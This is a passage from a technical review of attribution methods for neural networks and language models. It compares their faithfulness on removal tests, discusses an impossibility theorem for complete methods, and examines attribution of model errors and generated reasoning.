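- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The possible models include functions that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.
- The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

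The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling, and decides between them from the feature's score. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of a correct decision under each behaviour, for the least favourable model in each case. The theorem states that

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

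The proof constructs models with the same score and different local behaviour. One feature is enough to see how. At an input of 1 with a baseline of 0, take

$$f_A = x, \qquad f_B = \min(3x,\; 2-x), \qquad f_C = \min(2x,\; 1).$$

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives each of them a score of 1. But near the input, $f_A$ rises, $f_B$ falls and $f_C$ is flat. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features, because a feature gets the same score as here when it is the only one the model uses. We can also produce any score without changing the behaviour near the input, by changing the output at the baseline.

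The theorem covers SHAP and IG. It doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they describe the model near the input, or occlusion, rollout, IFR and IBA, because they aren't complete in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. But a method outside the theorem isn't necessarily reliable. Rollout, for example, gives the same scores for every target, so it can't show whether raising a feature would help or hurt.

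The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. It establishes neither point, because SHAP and IG satisfy both of its requirements on methods, and complete methods can't disagree at all in the one-feature example. Ancona and colleagues' result about removing sets of features is closer to what Sarpong and Commey describe.

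Training might rarely produce the kind of models in the worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and IG did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

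These results don't make IG's scores wrong. For all three functions above, the score of 1 equals the increase in output from the baseline. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves on nearby inputs can run it on them, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Does agreement with gradients show faithfulness?

Abnar and Zuidema treat higher correlations with blank-out and gradients as evidence that rollout and flow are better than raw attention. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to using gradients as a standard because gradient methods disagree with one another.

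That objection has a precise form. If two standards have a rank correlation of 0 with each other, as IG and SmoothGrad nearly did on photographs, and a method has correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with them, then

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 \le 1.$$

A method that correlates at 0.9 with one gradient method can't correlate above 0.44 with the other, so it would look excellent or mediocre depending on which one the researcher had chosen as the standard.

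Matching the gradient can also be the wrong aim. For OR at (1, 1), a method that matched the gradient exactly would assign zero to both inputs, although together they account for the whole output. Low agreement is hard to interpret too. DistilBERT's correlation of 0.13 may be low because rollout is a poor attribution method, or because the classifier was already confident and its gradients were therefore small and noisy.

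Rollout also gives the same ranking whichever answer is being explained, while blank-out scores depend on the answer. In a classifier with two classes, anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. If the blank-out scores keep their signs, a rollout ranking that has a correlation of 0.71 with them for "singular" must have one of −0.71 for "plural". At best, rollout's agreement with blank-out shows that it finds words that matter, but not which answer they support.

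Agreement between methods is better evidence when their calculations have little in common. LTP and patching work differently, so their agreement on the most important heads is stronger evidence than agreement between LTP and AttnLRP would be.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This could help users who would otherwise get conflicting explanations. But training can increase agreement by making the model closer to linear near its inputs, and many methods give similar results in that case anyway. The agreement would then be a property of the new model and wouldn't show which method was right about the old one.

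## Faithfulness results for the three families side by side

Few studies have compared methods from different families on the same removal test. Most were run by researchers introducing their own method, who also chose the models, the data, the fill value and the settings of the competing methods.

### Image classifiers

In 2020, Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with gradient and perturbation methods on the image classifier ResNet-50. They replaced tiles 8 pixels wide and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so a higher score is better and a random order scores zero on average. IBA scored 0.572, guided backpropagation 0.491, integrated gradients (IG) 0.401 and the best version of occlusion 0.228.

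IBA had an advantage because Schulz and colleagues had tuned its settings on this test. Guided backpropagation beat IG by 0.09, although its heatmaps hardly change when the weights in much of the network are randomized, which casts doubt on the test. A map that mostly outlines objects can evidently do well here, since the classifier usually needs the object.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared existing methods on four classifiers they trained to recognise defect patterns in semiconductor wafer maps, where each pixel marks a chip as working or faulty. They explained ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, with attention rollout, and the other three with Grad-CAM at the last spatial layer. One of those three, Swin-Tiny, is also a transformer, but it keeps a grid of features, as a convolutional network does. They also applied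 RISE, the perturbation method that averages over random masks, to all four.

The table gives deletion scores, the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first. Lower scores are better. The last two columns come from a second dataset, photographs of industrial products with visible defects.

| Classifier and its own method | Wafers, own method, zero fill | Wafers, own method, blur fill | Wafers, RISE, zero fill | Products, own method | Products, RISE |
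|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

When masked regions were filled with zeros, rollout on ViT-Tiny did much better than Grad-CAM on the other classifiers, and the order was the same in all three training runs. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a method is more faithful when it uses the operations through which the model moves information.

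The first column is weak evidence for that, because it compares different classifiers as well as different methods. A classifier that loses confidence whenever a few pixels disappear will give almost any heatmap a low deletion score. The heatmaps also differ in resolution. Rollout scores 256 patches of each wafer, while Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny starts from the last layer's two-by-two grid. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that resolution and directness vary together across their models.

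Comparing methods on the same classifier avoids the first problem. On the wafers, RISE beat each classifier's own method by a wide margin, though it needed 4,000 forward passes per image. But RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. Only rollout and Grad-CAM were also tested with blurred pixels, where rollout lost its lead, so it isn't clear how much of RISE's margin would remain with a different fill.

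On the product photographs, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE on all three classifiers where it was used, and RISE had a better deletion score than rollout on ViT-Tiny. The ranking was reversed on insertion scores, where higher is better, for three of the four classifiers. On ResNet18, for example, RISE had an insertion score of 0.905, against 0.846 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did better on both tests only on DenseNet121, where the insertion scores were nearly equal.

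A finer grid of masks didn't improve RISE. On ViT-Tiny, its deletion score worsened from 0.656 to 0.989 when the grid went from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16, although the second figure comes from 50 photographs instead of 200. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four classifiers' own methods on the products, but its maps overlapped most with the marked defects, so an inspector would probably have trusted them most.

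### Text classifiers

In 2022, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà reported that their vector-based method, ALTI, was more faithful than gradient methods on text classifiers. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a broader comparison in 2025 to test their method, AGF, which uses attention weights multiplied by their gradients as capacities in a flow network. They used a pre-trained transformer classifier for each of five datasets: short film reviews (SST2), longer film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and news articles (AG News).

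They masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. A good ranking gives a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives a single score, which should be close to zero for a random order:

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
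|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.231 | 0.091 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| Plain attention flow | 0.172 | 0.252 | 0.245 | – | 0.246 |
| LIME | 0.189 | 0.271 | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.274 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.328 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.324 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| AGF | 0.343 | 0.484 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.361 |

The missing figure is due to an apparent copying error in the paper. For plain attention flow on Amazon, the paper reports the same drop, 0.388, for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens, and the two log-odds scores are also identical. No other method's drop for the lowest-scoring tokens on that dataset exceeds 0.174.

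Plain attention flow did worse than IG on all four remaining datasets, by 0.034 to 0.095, and rollout did worse still. The two perturbation methods mostly ranked between flow and IG, although Kernel SHAP did slightly better than IG on IMDB. On these classifiers, then, the methods that use only attention weights were the least faithful of the three families.

AGF beat IG on every dataset, but it needs gradients. On the removal of high-scoring tokens alone, its lead over IG was 0.148 on IMDB but just 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. On Yelp, two older methods did better than AGF overall: AttCAT, which combines features, gradients and attention weights, and a version of relevance propagation. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht blame slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews, but it isn't obvious why those should hurt AGF more than its rivals.

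### Two tests of Information Flow Routes

Results conflict most sharply for language models. Two 2026 studies tested token scores from Information Flow Routes (IFR), which did very well in one study and worse than random in the other.

Chen and colleagues tested it against their own method, UNPACK, and two versions of relevance propagation on GPT-2 small. They took 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and set token embeddings to zero, once starting with the most relevant tokens (MoRF) and once with the least relevant (LeRF). The score is the area between the two curves, in units of probability.

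| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| IFR | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK's lead over IFR is far too small to matter. IFR's lead over AttnLRP is more surprising, because IFR gives the same scores whichever word we want to explain.

Jantsch and colleagues tested their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), on larger models. The table below shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. Known 1000 consists of short factual statements to complete, SQuAD of questions about a passage, and IMDb of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. "Mean attention" is the attention from the last token to each earlier token, averaged over the network.

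| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| IFR | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

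IFR did worse than a random order on two of the three datasets. Neither study's comparison of token attributions included a perturbation method such as LIME or occlusion, so we can't use their results to rank that family on language models.

### What could explain the conflict

The two metrics are nearly the same. Jantsch and colleagues also set embeddings to zero. For their "disruption" curve, they remove the highest-scoring tokens, which is MoRF. For their "recovery" curve, they keep only the highest-scoring tokens, which is LeRF read backwards. The score in the table is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve. They appear to report probabilities as percentages of the original, since some of their scores for internal components exceed 100. This would give more weight to prompts where the model's original probability was low, but it is unlikely to make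 a method that worked on 99% of sentences do worse than chance.

A random order should score about zero, but it scores 8.56 on Known 1000, probably because the recovery and disruption averages both start at one token instead of none. The recovery average would then include the intact prompt, and the disruption average would include the fully erased one. This would add as much as 10 points to every method's score with ten tokens, but at most 1 point with 100 tokens, which fits the large offset on short factual prompts and the small one on longer texts. We should therefore compare each method with the random row. On Known 1000, IFR scores almost 13 points below random.

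The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict either. Jantsch and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, including GPT-2 Large, a bigger relative of the model that Chen and colleagues used:

| Model | Known 1000, random | Known 1000, IFR | SQuAD, random | SQuAD, IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | −4.27 | 1.75 | 12.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.47 | −2.46 | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.12 | −4.52 | 1.11 | 22.72 |
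| Mistral-7B | 6.71 | −5.54 | 0.05 | 20.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.79 | 7.86 | – | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 7.88 | 0.59 | – | – |

IFR was below random on Known 1000 in all six models and above random on SQuAD in all four models tested on it. The Llama-2 figure for SQuAD is doubtful, because it is printed as 2.65 but the recovery and disruption scores beside it differ by 13.67. Both values are above random. IFR can therefore score above or below random on the same model, depending on the prompts.

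The remaining differences are in the text, the target and the choice of tokens to remove. Chen and colleagues explained GPT-2's most probable next token. They kept only sentences of 8 to 45 tokens where this was an alphabetic word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets were line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the context is destroyed. Known 1000 instead tests specific facts, and the target is the correct answer. On SQuAD and IMDb, the researchers removed tokens only from the passage or the review, and left the question and instructions in place.

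A method does worse than random only if it consistently ranks the decisive tokens near the bottom. In a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Marie Curie is", the decisive tokens are probably the name and "tongue". IFR measures how much of the final vector each token supplied, and much of that vector may concern grammar, such as the fact that a noun should come next. In ordinary text, the tokens that supply this grammatical information may also best predict the next word, but they do little to narrow down the answer to a factual question. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it. An easy first step would be to look at which tokens IFR ranks highest on Known 1000.

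Ignoring the target can't be the whole explanation, because mean attention also gives the same scores for every possible answer, yet it was among the best methods on Known 1000.

Implementation may partly explain the result. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of IFR from its published definition. IFR was designed to extract a graph of important connections, not to rank every token, so researchers who want token scores have to decide whether to drop weak connections first. Dropping them would leave many tokens tied at zero, but ties should push the result towards random, not below it.

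The choice of target matters much more for relevance propagation. When Chen and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain GPT-2's raw logit, only 6% of sentences had a positive area, compared with 99% after they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary. The raw-logit attributions mostly explained the offset that all of GPT-2's logits share. Someone who tested only the raw logit would have ranked AttnLRP far below IFR, even though the poor result came from the choice of target rather than the method.

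### Mean attention against gradients

The strong results for mean attention count against the view that attention weights make poor attributions. Across all the models and datasets in the LTP study, mean attention beat IG in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Mistral-7B on Known 1000. On Qwen3-4B with SQuAD, mean attention scored 79.86 and IG scored 8.60.

Rollout starts from the same attention weights but scored below random on Known 1000 in every model. Multiplying the weights through dozens of layers therefore seems to make the attributions worse in these models, as we might expect from rollout's bias towards early tokens. The simple average avoids that bias, but it leaves out everything that happens before the last token attends to the prompt.

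SQuAD may suit attention unusually well. Jantsch and colleagues kept only questions whose answers are one or two words from the passage, so a model can answer by copying, and the head that copies a word has to attend to it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's classifiers don't have to copy any single word, and on them IG beat raw attention on all five datasets. The two studies also used different kinds of transformer, so the tasks may not be the only reason their results differ.

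IMDb has a different limitation: the model's answer hardly depended on how much of the review remained, so the tests can show little difference between a good ranking and a poor one. When tokens were removed or restored in random order, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 85% of its original probability for the answer on average. On Known 1000, random removal left only 14% on average, because losing almost any word ruined the prediction.

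### How secure LTP's lead is

LTP had the best score in 10 of the same 12 comparisons. DePass beat it 20.50 to 15.83 on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, and mean attention beat it 31.85 to 26.32 on IMDb with Llama-2-7B. The paper's captions nevertheless describe LTP's lead as consistent.

Its results come from a single run. LTP's default settings scored 30.17 on IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B in the main table, but 38.26 in a separate experiment on how LTP divides credit inside the network. This 8-point difference is larger than the gaps between several of the competing methods. The two experiments may have used different reviews.

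That experiment does help answer whether tokens should get credit for directing attention. When LTP sent all the credit in attention through the values, it scored 28.37. Giving half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys raised this to 38.26, while giving the values nothing lowered it to 6.78. On GPT-2 small, AttnLRP likewise beat CP-LRP, which gives no credit to the queries and keys.

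You et al. had found the opposite on one sentiment dataset, where CP-LRP's scores matched the effects of single removals much better than AttnLRP's did. They removed one token at a time and correlated the scores with the sizes of the effects, while the two later studies removed tokens cumulatively and used only the order of the scores. Scores can be poor estimates of each token's effect and still rank the tokens well for cumulative removal.

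LTP uses much the same rules as AttnLRP, which sharpens the conflict between their results against IFR. AttnLRP trailed IFR on GPT-2 small, whereas LTP beat IFR by more than 17 points on GPT-2 Large. Nobody has yet run all three methods on the same prompts.

### Rankings of internal components

These results cover only the ranking of input tokens. IFR's routes are meant to show which internal connections mattered, and a poor token ranking doesn't refute them. Jantsch and colleagues also ranked all of a model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons, then removed or restored them in order of importance.

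On Llama-3.1-8B with Known 1000, IFR scored 34.40 in this test, well above 7.78 for a random order. About three quarters of that advantage came from the disruption half of the test, where removing IFR's top components reduced the answer's probability to nearly zero. Keeping only those components gave a recovery score of 34.72, little more than the 27.55 from keeping random ones. Nearly every method passed the disruption test, including a crude ranking of neurons by activation strength. Language models seem to fail so easily when they lose strongly active components that this half of the test barely separates good rankings from bad ones.

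Recovery scores separated the methods better. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activation gave 93.43, attribution patching gave 81.39 and LTP gave 123.50. A score above 100 means that the selected components made the answer more likely than the whole model did. Such a score is useful for finding components that support an answer, but it isn't obviously a sign of faithfulness, because the whole model also contains components that oppose the answer, and a complete explanation of its output would have to include them.

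LTP didn't lead in every test here either. On GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scored 230.65 to LTP's 191.11 with Known 1000, and also led on the repeated-name task. According to the paper, LTP needed fewer components to restore the original probability, and attribution patching overtook it only as more were added. A user who wants a short list of components might therefore prefer LTP, even though attribution patching scored better on the area under the whole curve.

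### Explaining real mistakes

Tan and colleagues studied how well attribution works on language models' mistakes in ordinary benchmarks. They collected 926 failures in instruction following, mathematics, programming and tool use. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

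Only about 200 failures qualified. In the instruction-following and tool-use benchmarks, roughly two thirds of failures were excluded because they had no suitable alternative token. The results therefore cover mistakes that depend on a single token, which may be easier to explain than mistakes that build up over several steps.

Masking the input tokens that AttnLRP scored highest, about two on average, was enough to make the model stop predicting the wrong token. AttnLRP's top scores therefore identify tokens that affect these errors. This doesn't test the rest of the ranking, and the model may still give a wrong answer after the masking.

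The explanations were fairly stable when the researchers changed the alternative token. Across 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the top ten tokens stayed the same. Some of this stability is expected, because the wrong token was half of each comparison and did not change.

The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one case, a user forbade commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. AttnLRP gave the word "commas" no score against the error in that model, but a clearly negative score in a larger one. This diagnosis depends partly on human judgement about which tokens should matter. We can test it by removing "commas", which should hardly affect the smallest model's choice if the diagnosis is right.

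Errors in mathematics were the hardest to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced attribution through the layers. One model computed a power of 1.0175 as roughly 1.4 and then predicted the wrong next digit. Token scores can show that the model used the base and the exponent, but not where the calculation went wrong.

### Tracing credit through generated reasoning

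Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Tan and colleagues switched this off in three of their four benchmarks. When they switched it back on for 21 instruction-following failures, 16 led to the same diagnosis. In four others, the model made a different mistake, and in one it never stopped writing. These results suggest that AttnLRP can still be used when a model reasons first, but they don't show how the prompt affected the answer through the reasoning.

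Suppose a prompt reads "Add 3 and 5, write the sum in words, and say whether it is odd or even." The model writes "eight" and then "even". An attribution for "even" might give 0.9 to the word "eight" and 0.1 to the phrase "odd or even". The numbers 3 and 5 get 0, although the answer depends on them.

An attribution graph fixes this by also explaining the intermediate word. If the scores for "eight" are 0.3 for "3", 0.3 for "5" and 0.4 for "in words", multiplying the scores along each path and adding up the results gives "3" and "5" 0.27 each. For a long chain, we would repeat this at every generated token, as FlashTrace does for a limited number of steps.

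Removal tests involve the same choice. If we delete "3" from the prompt but leave "eight" in the model's reasoning, the model will probably still answer "even", and a method that ignores the 3 will look faithful. If the model rewrites its reasoning, the answer may change, and the same method will look wrong. The first test measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer and the second measures its total effect, so a comparison of methods has to state which test it used.

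Multiplying scores along a path can also give a high score to a phrase that doesn't affect the answer. In the example, "in words" gets 0.36, more than either number, but without that phrase the model would write "8" and still answer "even". The phrase determined only how the model wrote the sum, which didn't matter for the answer. A contrastive target helps if we choose it based on what the next step depends on. When we explain "eight" against "nine" instead of against every other token, "in words" supports both equally, so its contribution cancels.
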